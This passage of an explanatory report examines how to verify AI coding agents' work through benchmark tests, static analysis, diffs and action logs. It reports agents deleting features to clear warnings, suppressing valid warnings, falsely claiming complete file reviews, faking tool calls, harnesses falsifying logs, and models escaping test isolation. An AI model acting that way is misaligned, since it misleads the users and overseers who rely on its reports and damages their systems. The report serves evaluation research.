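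Some of the new tests were too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 in which the added tests enforced details specific to the reference patch. They corrected those tests. Leaving out the new tests for these 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%, so nearly a quarter of the rejections come from tasks whose new tests were at first too strict.

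The estimates of 11% and 20% are not directly comparable, because the studies tested different agents and defined "wrong" differently. Wang and colleagues counted a patch as wrong only if a person could establish the fault from the issue and the code. In SWE-ABS, Yu and colleagues counted every patch that failed the corrected tests, which take their expected results from the reference patch. Yu and colleagues therefore probably counted as wrong some patches that Wang and colleagues would have left undecided. Both studies still found a substantial number of clear errors in a benchmark whose tasks people had already screened.

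### Correct patches that fail

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommended using the newer SWE-Bench Pro until better benchmarks became available. Its tasks are longer and cover several programming languages. On the 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June after finding that some models had copied solutions from a project's history. OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation in an audit of its own.

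OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter read the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. These were then reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents that could access the project and run its tests investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This pipeline labelled 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, forming a view before they saw the pipeline's analysis. They labelled 249 tasks broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

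The audit sorted the flaws into four kinds, which do not all bias a score in the same direction.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce details of one implementation that the task never states, so working solutions fail | Too low |
| Underspecified task | Hidden tests enforce requirements that nobody could reasonably infer from the description | Too low |
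| Low-coverage tests | The tests barely check the requested feature, so incomplete work passes | Too high |
| Misleading task | The description points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests, so an agent that follows it fails | Too low |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The task description specified a single space, but the hidden test expected two. An agent that followed the instructions exactly would fail the test and appear unable to do the task.

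Most of the flaws OpenAI found were kinds that lower scores. The pipeline identified low-coverage tests as the problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, while low coverage was the label engineers chose most often for 9.4%. These figures probably understate the false passes, because only the 286 flagged tasks received a close review. Reviewers are also less likely to notice an incomplete patch that passes than a failed attempt, which gives them an error to investigate. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, agents' scores fell by 16.46 points on average, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

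An earlier audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks also found many lenient tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, describes a task for NodeBB, a program for running discussion forums. The task was to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. In another task, from the software project flipt, the tests were wrong. They had been copied from a version in which the operator "is not one of" did the same as "is one of". The test expected "false" for the condition "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159, 4", which is true, so a correct implementation would fail and one that reproduced the original bug would pass.

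The top score on SWE-Bench Pro is evidence that the benchmark has both false passes and false fails. A model that passes 80.3% of 731 tasks has passed about 587. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The engineers' higher count of broken tasks raises that minimum to 105. Lenient tests account for some of these passes. An agent can also sometimes guess an unstated detail, or it may have seen the solution in training, which OpenAI had found to help models pass underspecified tests in SWE-bench Verified.

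Hidden tests often refer to parts of the code by name, so a working solution fails if the agent chose a different name for a function or put it in a different file. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) audited the benchmark SWE-Milestone and found that 25 of its 98 graded tasks had a test that relied on a name or file path the agent was not given and could not infer. Units of code with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one.

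Some of that gap could reflect harder tasks, so Ding also removed one hidden name at a time from the reference solution. The tests then failed to compile in 126 of 128 cases, although nothing else in the solution had changed. Leaving out the affected tests did not materially change the ranking of the agents, so the flaw distorted the scores as measures of ability more than it distorted the comparison between agents. In four other benchmarks, a third or more of the tasks had this flaw where the descriptions came from release notes or a model's summary, but almost none did where people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

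An audit trail would help readers interpret a leaderboard score. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with one that includes audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaned-up subset of the tasks.

### A test that passes for the wrong reason: Django's flush

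A test may check that the right event occurred without checking what caused it. Gao found an example in a Django repair, where an agent made a test pass but left the requested operation broken.

Programs often hold their output in memory and send it in batches. Flushing immediately sends any output still in memory, so a user sees "Working..." while the program is still working. Django wraps the output stream of its commands in an object, but calling `flush()` on this wrapper had no effect on the underlying stream. The task was to make that call flush the underlying stream.

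The official test replaces the underlying stream's flush operation with a mock, a stand-in that records whether it was called. The test writes "Working...", calls `flush()` on the wrapper, writes "OK", and then asserts that the underlying flush was called, without checking when.

The model Qwen3-Coder-30B changed `write()` so that every write also flushed the stream, but did not fix the wrapper's ineffective `flush()`. Another model, Devstral Small 2, made `flush()` pass the call on to the stream, as the official fix does. Both patches passed the official test.

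| Step in the test | Official repair | Qwen's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Write "Working..." | No flush | Stream flushed |
| Call `flush()` | Stream flushed | No flush |
| Write "OK" | No flush | Stream flushed |
| Original assertion: was the stream ever flushed? | Yes, so the test passes | Yes, so the test passes |
| After a reset: did `flush()` itself flush the stream? | Yes, so the test passes | No, so the test fails |

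The last row shows Gao's correction. After the first write, the modified test clears the record of earlier calls, then calls `flush()` and checks whether a new call reached the stream. Qwen's patch fails and the other two pass. A patch that flushes on every write can still pass, though this might be wasteful, because the test checks only whether `flush()` itself works.

A second check showed that Qwen's patch also caused a regression. Some output objects accept writes but have no flush operation. The original code and the official repair both work with these objects, but with Qwen's patch, writing to one raises an error.

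The original assertion was a weak check even on correct repairs. When Gao removed the explicit call to `flush()` from the test, the official repair still passed. Python closes a stream object when it disposes of it, and closing flushes the stream, which appears to have produced the recorded call. The assertion failed when Gao also kept the wrapper in memory, so that Python could not dispose of it, and bypassed the wrapper's writes. A write, an explicit `flush()` or the final clean-up could each satisfy the assertion, but the task concerned only the explicit `flush()`.

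This evidence comes from one issue and one faulty patch. Qwen produced identical patches under two experimental conditions, and Gao counts them as one. The case shows how such a false pass can happen, but not how often. It also doesn't show that Qwen was aiming at the test, since a model might flush on every write through a misunderstanding. A later section covers the related problem of agents fitting their work to tests they can see.

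### When a run never reaches the test

When a run ends in an error before the test starts, Gao records the result as "unknown" because the behaviour under test has not been checked.

In another Django task, four attempted repairs each broke a function that Django uses to run commands. Django's test runner uses the same function to start up, so it crashed before running either of the two requested tests, and both results were unknown. Three of the attempts ended without claiming success, but in the fourth the agent announced a fix.

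To find out whether the patches would pass the tests, Gao restored the original function while the test runner started, then put the agent's version back before the tests began. Both tests then ran and failed for all four patches. This result is useful for diagnosis but applies only to the altered set-up. Even if a patch had passed both tests, it would still have stopped Django's test runner from starting in normal use.

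An agent repairing one function in pytest, a widely used testing tool, deleted the return value of the function next to it. Pytest needs that second function in order to start, so it crashed and all four tests ended as unknown. When Gao restored only the deleted line, the three tests of existing behaviour passed and the test of the requested repair failed. The crash had hidden that the agent hadn't fixed the original problem, and that the deleted line was the only damage it had done to anything those three tests covered.

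Counting an unknown result, such as a crashed test run, as a fail can be unfair to the agent, since a faulty test set-up can make even a correct repair fail. If the patch caused the crash, rejecting it is right, but the crash doesn't show whether the requested behaviour works. An evaluator can usually tell whether the patch or the environment caused the crash by running the same tests on the reference patch in the same environment. If that run crashes too, the environment is the likely cause.

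Counting an unknown result as a pass is worse. Gao tested a helper script from Superpowers, a public toolkit for coding agents, on a machine without npm, which the script needs to start the tests. The script could report that all the tests were clean although none had run. A program that checks only for reported failures will also record a pass whenever a crash prevents the tests from reporting anything.

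Lu and colleagues record each run as a pass, a stable failure or unresolved. An unresolved run earns no credit for accepting a correct patch or rejecting a wrong one, but it still counts in the total, so a test suite cannot improve its score by crashing on difficult cases.

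## What do compilers, type checkers and linters add?

Static analysis tools read code instead of running it, so they can find faults in lines that no test reaches. They also don't need an expected answer for each input, because one rule applies to a whole project or programming language. Their weakness is that these general rules don't specify what a particular program is for.

### How a tool reaches a verdict without running the code

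Most tools start by parsing the code, turning it into a tree of statements and expressions according to the language's grammar. If an agent leaves out a closing bracket in the date parser, the compiler can't build a valid tree and reports a syntax error.

A type checker then works out what kind of value each expression produces and whether the surrounding code accepts it. For example, if the agent changes the parser to return text instead of a date, the type checker will report any line that subtracts one result from another to count the days until payment.

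Linters mostly use rules that match suspicious patterns in the code. For example, one rule in SonarQube, a widely used analyser, flags `\n` in certain Java formatting commands, because `%n` gives the right line ending on every operating system.

Data-flow tracking follows a value from its source to where the program uses it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, written by the company's engineers, gives an example from the encryption library OpenSSL. The code called a function to get a time, then read the length of the result. Facebook's tool Infer found that the function could return null, meaning no value, which would make reading the length an error. The null originated several nested function calls away, and Infer's explanation had 61 steps. A test would have found this fault only by making the inner function fail at the right moment.

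### Why no tool can decide every question

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, limits all such tools. If a question about what programs do when they run has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no tool can answer it correctly for every program.

If a tool could always tell whether a program will ever misread a date, it could also be used to determine whether any program eventually finishes. Someone could take any program and write a new one that runs it silently, then misreads a date on purpose. The new program misreads a date only if the original finishes, so checking the new program for that error would settle whether the original finishes. Alan Turing proved that no program can settle that question in every case, so no such tool can exist.

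Tools therefore have to approximate. *Static Program Analysis*, by Møller and Schwartzbach, points out that an analysis with the right approximations can still cover every possible run and guarantee a property, which testing cannot do. A type checker does this by rejecting some programs that would have run without trouble, so that the programs it accepts are free of certain errors.

When an analysis cannot determine whether a fault is real, reporting it risks a false alarm, and leaving it out risks missing a real fault. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Facebook's engineers accept more false alarms from security checks than from style advice, because a missed security fault does more harm.

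False alarms can do harm if an agent acts on them. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes a SonarQube warning that a private field in a Java class was never used. SonarQube's documentation says to remove such fields. But a marker on the class caused another library to generate code that used the field, so removing it would have broken the program. A later version of SonarQube recognises this case.

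Joos and colleagues checked 291 warnings by hand, one for each SonarQube rule broken in their projects. Their verdicts imply that 86 (30%) were false alarms. The rate in everyday use could be quite different, because a few common rules produce most warnings.

### Which claims the tools can settle

| Claim in a work report | What can settle it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "It compiles" | A build of the delivered version | Whether the program does the right thing; any file that the build leaves out |
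| "No calls to the renamed function remain" | The compiler, in languages such as Java and Rust | Callers outside the project; in Python, calls whose names the program assembles as it runs |
| "No lint errors" | The linter's full output under the project's settings | Faults that no active rule describes; warnings that someone has silenced |
| "The bug is fixed" | No static tool alone | Whether the program now does what the developer wanted |

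Static tools cannot confirm that a bug is fixed. For example, a date parser that swaps the day and the month can still return a valid date of the right type without breaking any of the rules these tools check.

Joos and colleagues measured how much each check contributes when an agent fixes static-analysis warnings. They ran an agent built on the small model GPT-4.1 mini on 1,000 SonarQube warnings. Its patches had to pass three checks: the project builds, the warning is gone with no new ones, and the existing tests pass. With all three checks switched off, 249 of the agent's patches would have failed at least one of them. Requiring a successful build reduced that to 123, and adding the static analysis reduced it to 9.

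Only those nine were left for the tests to catch. The task was to satisfy the analyser, and 87.7% of the warnings concerned untidy code rather than bugs or security, so this doesn't mean tests are less useful in general.

### Why new warnings are the ones to count

Established projects tend to have many warnings already. Joos and colleagues found 95,083 in 132 Java projects, an average of about 720 each. If an agent's patch takes a project from 720 warnings to 721, the total is almost useless for judging the agent's work, but the extra warning may matter a great deal. Evaluators therefore run the same tool before and after the change and compare the results.

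Developers are also more likely to fix issues that their current change introduced. Facebook's engineers first ran Infer every night on the whole Android codebase and assigned 20 to 30 of the reported issues to developers, who fixed almost none. The engineers then had Infer comment on each proposed change, reporting only issues the change introduced. Developers fixed over 70% of these, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same. They said this was because the new reports concerned code they were already thinking about.

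New warnings are hard to identify by line number, because adding one line at the top of a file moves every warning below it. Infer compares the fault type and the parts of the message that don't depend on position. Joos and colleagues map each old line to its new place, but if an agent deletes a line and puts it back elsewhere, the line's old warning still counts as new.

In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) studied 453 patches for Python projects that had passed their tests. Two Claude and two DeepSeek models wrote the patches, and the researchers ran the analyser CodeQL on each project before and after the patch. Depending on the model, between 5.3% and 14.8% of the patches increased the number of warnings. Fewer than 2.5% reduced it, and most left it unchanged.

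The developers' patches for the same tasks did far worse on this measure, with 50.5% leaving more warnings. SWE-bench treats these patches as correct, so an increase in warnings is a reason to inspect the code but doesn't prove a fault. Some of the increase may also come from moved code. However, a second tool, CodeScene, which scores how easy code is to maintain, marked 19.6% of the developers' patches as worse, within the models' range of 15.8% to 26.3%.

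The net count can also hide new warnings. Sun and colleagues found patches that removed a warning in one place and caused the same kind of warning in another, leaving the total unchanged. Reading the list of new warnings is safer than relying on the total.

### Rules that the code does not reveal

An analyser can only enforce the rules it has, and many of a project's rules are found only in a contributors' guide or aren't written down at all. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested how much this matters. Wynter's company, CodeAssure Labs, sells CodeAssure, the checker that performed best in the study.

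Wynter prepared 30 pull requests for ten open-source projects in five programming languages. Five of the pull requests were correct, and the other 25 contained 31 planted defects. A few defects were visible from the code alone, such as calls that still used a renamed function's old name. Most broke a project rule, such as one that forbids data-storage code from importing web-page code, or one that requires a test for every new command.

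Nine free tools, run with their standard settings, found 8 of the 31 planted defects. The Rust compiler and its linter found six of these, including a broken rename and three forbidden dependencies that happened to form a loop, which Rust doesn't allow. The 23 defects that the free tools missed broke project-specific rules that none of the tools had. CodeAssure found at least part of each defect, but Wynter had configured it with each project's rules, including the types of rule that the defects broke. The comparison therefore measures the value of written rules, not the quality of CodeAssure as an analyser. Several of the free tools also accept custom rules.

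Wynter then had three Claude models repair the pull requests, five times each per condition. The agent either reviewed the change by itself or received CodeAssure's findings, each with a location and a repair goal but no patch. A repair counted only if the defect was gone, the code compiled and the new feature was still there.

When the models were given the findings, the share of runs that ended in a repair rose from 26% to 69% for Haiku 4.5, from 46% to 90% for Sonnet 5.5 and from 45% to 93% for Fable 5.1. The gain came almost entirely from the project's own rules. For defects visible in the code, the models already succeeded in 14 or 15 of 15 runs without the findings, counted before checking whether the code compiled.

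Agents given CodeAssure's findings also had different instructions and could make a second attempt, so the findings may not account for the whole gain. Wynter wrote the scoring rules before any agent ran and published the outcome of every run, but the agents' logs and patches are available only under a confidentiality agreement. The agents had no compiler. Of 851 repairs that had passed an initial check of the text, 50 did not compile, all of them in Rust or C++. An ordinary build would have exposed those errors while the agent was still working.

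An agent that treats a checker's output as complete can miss defects. In one pull request, a function had gained a new required input, which broke four calls to it. CodeAssure reported only one of the four. In four of five runs, Haiku corrected that call and stopped, and CodeAssure then reported nothing more. Without the findings, Haiku had repaired the defect in all five runs. The free linter Pylint reported all four calls.

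### When the warning goes and so does the feature

An agent can make a warning disappear without repairing anything, most simply by adding a comment that tells the analyser to skip the line. The agent that Joos and colleagues built does this deliberately for warnings it considers false alarms, and 303 of its 304 attempts passed all three checks. But they examined 100 such cases by hand and found that 19 of the warnings were valid.

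Wynter's agents often went further and deleted the code. The planted defect was usually in a file that the pull request had added, so deleting the file removed both the defect and the new feature. This literally satisfies an instruction to "fix any problems". Fable, the largest model, removed the feature in 44 of 125 runs when working alone.

The defect was gone in 80% of Fable's runs, but Fable had repaired the code in 45%. A score based only on whether the defect was gone would also have ranked Fable above Sonnet, which scored 72% but repaired the code slightly more often.

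CodeAssure's deletion check reports when a file that the pull request added has disappeared. Wynter also ran the agents with that check switched off but kept the other findings.

| Model | Feature removed, working alone | With findings, deletion check off | With findings, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 of 125 runs | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

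For Haiku and Sonnet, the other findings did little or nothing to prevent deletion. Adding the deletion check raised the share of successful repairs from 54% to 69% for Haiku and from 70% to 90% for Sonnet. Fable's rise, from 85% to 93%, was too small to rule out chance, partly because nine of the files it rewrote instead of deleting did not compile.

The check works on whole files, so agents could still delete code within a file. In 21 Python repairs, the agent kept the file but deleted a validator, which checks incoming data. Wynter found these deletions by reading the diffs (see the next section).

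Security patches can go wrong in a similar way. *PatchBench* (2026) tests agents on repairing vulnerabilities, and one of its checks is whether the patched program still behaves properly on harmless inputs. Without that check, the share of tasks counted as solved rose by 8.1 percentage points on average. Reviewers read all 18 patches by the agent Codex that failed only this check and judged that none fixed the vulnerability.

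### Security checks on working code

Static analysis could add the most to ordinary tests in the area of security, because a program can do everything its users ask and still let an attacker in. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of check. Its 105 tasks come from 41 C and C++ projects. Each task gives the agent the code that a human developer started from and the programming request that led the developer to introduce a memory fault.

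Chen and colleagues first compared the patch's test results with those of the human's version. They then ran a program that triggers the original vulnerability, to see whether the agent had reproduced it. Finally, they ran the scanner Semgrep on the code before and after the patch to look for other weaknesses. They called a patch "vulnerable" if the program triggered the vulnerability, and "suspicious" if Semgrep alone raised a new warning.

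The best combination, the SWE-agent harness with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced working code in 46.7% of tasks and working code that was also secure in 23.8%, so about half of its working solutions failed a security check.

Chen and colleagues examined 120 programs that Semgrep had flagged and judged 11.4% truly vulnerable, 39.0% risky under particular conditions and 49.6% false alarms, so the caution about Semgrep was justified. The false alarms have little effect on the overall result, because only 4.9% of all solutions were in the suspicious group. Comparing each patch with the human's version, instead of with the code before the change, would have cut that group to 2.6%, because developers doing the same task had set off many of the same warnings.

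*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) leaves static analysers out of its grading because they match patterns rather than test behaviour. Many tests in an existing security collection had the same problem. They searched the source text, so an agent could sometimes pass them by adding a particular comment. Wu and colleagues rewrote the tests to attack the running program, and confirmed that vulnerable code still failed when they pasted the correct fix into it as a comment.

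They gave six newer agents 450 tasks in seven languages, without mentioning security. The agents' code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in 25.1%. The best result on SecureVibeBench was similar, but the older agents tested there failed mostly because their code didn't work, while most of the newer agents' code worked but was open to attack.

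In one task, the model Kimi-K3 wrote a program that imports uploaded files. The program passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read the files with a standard command that lets an uploaded file determine which kinds of object the program creates. A pattern rule could flag that command, since the danger is visible in the code.

Other weaknesses depend on a policy that does not appear in the code, such as which data a reply may reveal or which addresses a server may contact. The six agents secured 0.7% of tasks involving data exposure and 2.4% of those involving server requests, compared with 34.3% for memory safety. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised the overall rate by 15 to 21 percentage points for three of the four models that Wu and colleagues retested, but the rates for these two weaknesses remained among the lowest. Like the free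 tools in Wynter's study, a scanner cannot report a breach of a policy it has not been given.

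## What can code diffs and action logs confirm?

Many claims in a work report are about what the agent did, not how well the code works. A reviewer can often confirm or refute these claims from diffs and action logs, without running the program.

### What a diff settles

Anyone with both versions of the code can recompute the diff, which makes some claims easy to check, such as the claim in the date-parser example that the agent changed nothing else. If an agent says it added tests and removed none, the added lines should include tests and the deleted lines should not. A reviewer should also look for new markers that tell the test runner to skip a test, and for changes to the settings that select which tests run. The deleted integration test that Transluce found would have appeared in the diff, although the agent's summary omitted it.

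Diffs also show unnecessary changes. When Wynter asked agents to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct, all three models edited the code in most of their runs when working alone, and Fable removed the new feature in 5 of 25 runs.

A diff has to compare the right two versions. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent merged changes for a pull request, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But the pull request took its code from a contributor's fork, a separate copy of the repository, and the agent had pushed to the main repository. A diff of the agent's own branch would have shown the changes even though the pull request was unchanged.

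A reviewer has to read the changed lines as well as the file names. One agent reported adding a tooltip, a small pop-up explanation, in seven places, but in one of them it had imported the tooltip code and never attached it to the button.

Even an accurate diff does not confirm that the change works. One agent in the same study raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The web page still requested 100 results at a time, which overrode the new default. The diff would have shown the new limit correctly, but the code that overrode it was in lines the agent had not changed.

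A diff misses work done outside the repository. It may also show no trace of an unapproved model or a bypassed approval, as Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence*. They work for JFrog, which sells release management software. They propose attaching a signed record of the agent's session to each change.

### How often descriptions disagree with diffs

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code changes in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. They gave each one a similarity score between 0 and 1:

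s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

The scope term measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. The file-type term measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, were changed. The task-type term measures whether the description's wording fits the kind of task, such as a bug fix.

A score below 0.61 counted as a high mismatch. A description that scores zero for file type therefore always counts as one, because the other two terms add up to at most 0.6. A description that scores zero only for scope or only for task type can still reach 0.7.

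The method flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand to validate the score. Its precision was 0.742 and its recall 0.548. These figures would result if the sample had 42 real mismatches and the score flagged 23 of them, along with 8 pull requests that had no mismatch.

The method missed nearly half of the mismatches in its validation sample, so its figure of 1.7% cannot establish the true rate. If precision and recall are the same across the whole collection, the corrected figure is about 550 mismatches, or 2.4%. But the researchers deliberately sampled across the range of scores, so flagged pull requests made up about 5% of the validation sample, three times their share of the collection. If unflagged pull requests across the collection instead contain mismatches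 as often as they did in the sample, about 3.3% of the time, the total is roughly 1,060 mismatches, or 4.6%. Neither assumption is secure, and the researchers also chose the 0.61 threshold using labelled validation data, which may make the method look more accurate than it is.

The score also doesn't measure whether a described change exists. If an agent claims to have fixed leap years but changes something else in the date parser, the description can still have a suitable length, mention the right kind of file and use the language of a bug fix. Yang and colleagues checked each claim against the log and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of work reports. This difference in method helps explain why the 1.7% figure is so much lower.

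Gong and colleagues classified 432 pull requests that they had judged partly or wholly mismatched. The most common problem, found in 45.4% of them, was a description that claimed changes the agent had not implemented. Another 22.0% had descriptions that left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained placeholder or boilerplate text. These percentages apply only to the mismatched pull requests.

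Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Unfinished work could cause both the mismatch and the rejection, so this difference doesn't prove that reviewers punish misleading descriptions. Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and projects accepted only eight of Copilot's. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some of the flagged pull requests were abandoned attempts.

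Excluding Copilot, the published figures imply acceptance rates of about 62% for flagged pull requests and 82% for the rest, which shrinks the gap from 52 percentage points to about 20. An association between flagging and acceptance remained after the researchers controlled for agent, task type and change size. They did not control for code quality, and they describe their results as observational.

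People also write inaccurate descriptions, and two studies compare theirs with agents'. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. The agents' descriptions were slightly more similar to their diffs, averaging 0.83 on one measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.78 for people's. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) found that agents described individual commits (saved sets of changes) better than people did, but summarised whole pull requests slightly worse. Their measure for whole pull requests compares the description with the commit messages, not the code, so it would miss an error that appears in both.

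These averages are weak evidence about false claims. Similarity scores measure whether two texts concern related things, so "adds a check" scores as very similar to "removes a check". When Gong and colleagues tried a language-similarity model as a detector, it flagged 60% of pull requests, and only about 8% of its flags in the validation sample were correct.

### Using the action log to check what an agent read

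An action log can confirm that an agent reviewed every file, because it includes the text that each tool call returned. Reading a file doesn't change it, so a diff wouldn't show the review.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built OverclaimBench in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Its five review tasks are a security audit, an infrastructure review, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of mathematical proofs and a plan for a software team's next few weeks of work. Each task has 100 to 519 files and one to four planted defects. All the files for a task fit within each proprietary model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The prompt asks the agent to state how it scoped its review.

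A file counts as "touched" if a tool result sent to the model included at least one line that appears in no other file in the task. Opening the file, searching it or printing many files at once can meet this test, but seeing only the file's name cannot. The test is lenient, because one line from a file of several hundred lines is enough.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three tasks. Of the 1,140 runs, 774 (67.9%) left at least one file untouched. Smyth and colleagues then compared each final report with the list of untouched files.

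| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| It left files untouched and said its coverage was partial | 152 | 76.8% |
| It left files untouched and did not mention the gap | 213 | 42.0% |
| It left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

The last two rows cover runs with misleading reports, which make up 80.4% of incomplete runs and 55% of all runs. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

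In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 falsely reported reading all 240 proofs in a review "in full" after touching only one. Other reports were accurate but misleading. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, which was true, but compiling a file does not show its text to the model, and it never touched 85 of the files except to compile them.

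In runs where the agent falsely claimed a complete review, it missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as in runs where it touched every file. Agents that admitted to partial coverage missed even more, so the false claim did not cause the misses. Unread files explain most of the misses. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. The false claim is harmful because it gives the user no reason to check the files the agent skipped.

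The log has to include the work of subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts to do part of the job. Some harnesses store subagent logs separately. Sonnet 5 used subagents in 61 of its 100 runs, so someone reading only the main log could have mistaken a subagent's work for work that was claimed but never done. Smyth and colleagues therefore combined the logs before measuring coverage.

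In a separate experiment, six models either had to use subagents or were forbidden to. Requiring subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but the total number of misleading reviews fell from about 276 to 183 because there were fewer incomplete reviews.

### What a record of reading leaves open

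Text that reaches a model may have no effect on its conclusions, so an action log can confirm that the model received the text but not that it checked it. Agents failed to report a defect about one time in six even when every line needed to identify it had appeared in the tool results. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, then certified that every step was justified. Accessing every file is even weaker evidence that an agent checked the contents, because in 17.8% of the runs where agents accessed every file, they read less than half of the lines.

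Reading selectively can be a sensible way to work. A reviewer who has to write one page about a service's main risks might search for dangerous patterns and open only the files that matter. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read about 100 of 221 files in full, searched the rest for particular faults, and accurately reported this to the user. Silence about unread files may or may not mislead, depending partly on what the user expected, so the explicit false claims, at 52.8% of incomplete runs, are firmer evidence than the 80.4% figure.

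File coverage can be read directly from the log, but deciding what a report claims takes judgement. Smyth and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report had claimed full coverage or only failed to mention the gap. The judge was consistent, but it could still be consistently wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends that evaluation logs also include the grader's input, instructions and decision, which would let others check such verdicts.

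The rates may not apply to everyday work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough reading, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

### Who wrote the log

In most systems, only the harness writes the log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

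Logs can be unintentionally incomplete. The harness SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the log lacked tool calls that the model had sent, and nothing in the log revealed the gap. Across five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

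How much a missing entry matters depends on the claim. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, shows that one genuine record of a violation can refute a claim about all of an agent's actions, but confirming the claim requires evidence that no action went unrecorded. If an agent says it never connected to the live database, a single logged connection proves it wrong, but the absence of one confirms the claim only if the log is complete. If the agent says it read every file, a missing entry counts against the claim, so a gap in the log could make an honest agent look dishonest.

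A digital signature can reveal that someone altered the log afterwards, but not that the harness left something out or wrote something false. Dai and colleagues made a harness falsify its own log in 28 runs, and the cryptographic seal passed verification every time.

Agents may also interfere with the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during internal security tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

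To catch altered logs, Dai and colleagues keep a second log outside the harness that records every message to and from the model and every program that runs. In a test whose rules they had fixed in advance, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. Among language models that read altered logs without this comparison, the best detected only about half of the changes.

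Recording the programs as well as the messages was important. In another test, a harness changed failing test output to passing output before either the model or the log received it, so the second log's copy of the messages contained the false output too. But that log also recorded the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs where tests had failed.

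## Why can work pass its tests and still not be what was asked?

Work can pass its tests without being what the developer asked for in two main ways. The agent may fit its work to the checks it can see, so that the tested behaviour works and the rest doesn't. Or the tests may leave out something users need, so that even an agent that never saw the tests can pass them without providing it. Both problems are worse when the tests are weak or wrong in the ways described earlier.

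### Visible tests and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the first problem by giving agents one set of tests and grading their work on another. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent receives a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, which it can run repeatedly as it works. *SpecBench* then grades the result on an average of 93 hidden tests.

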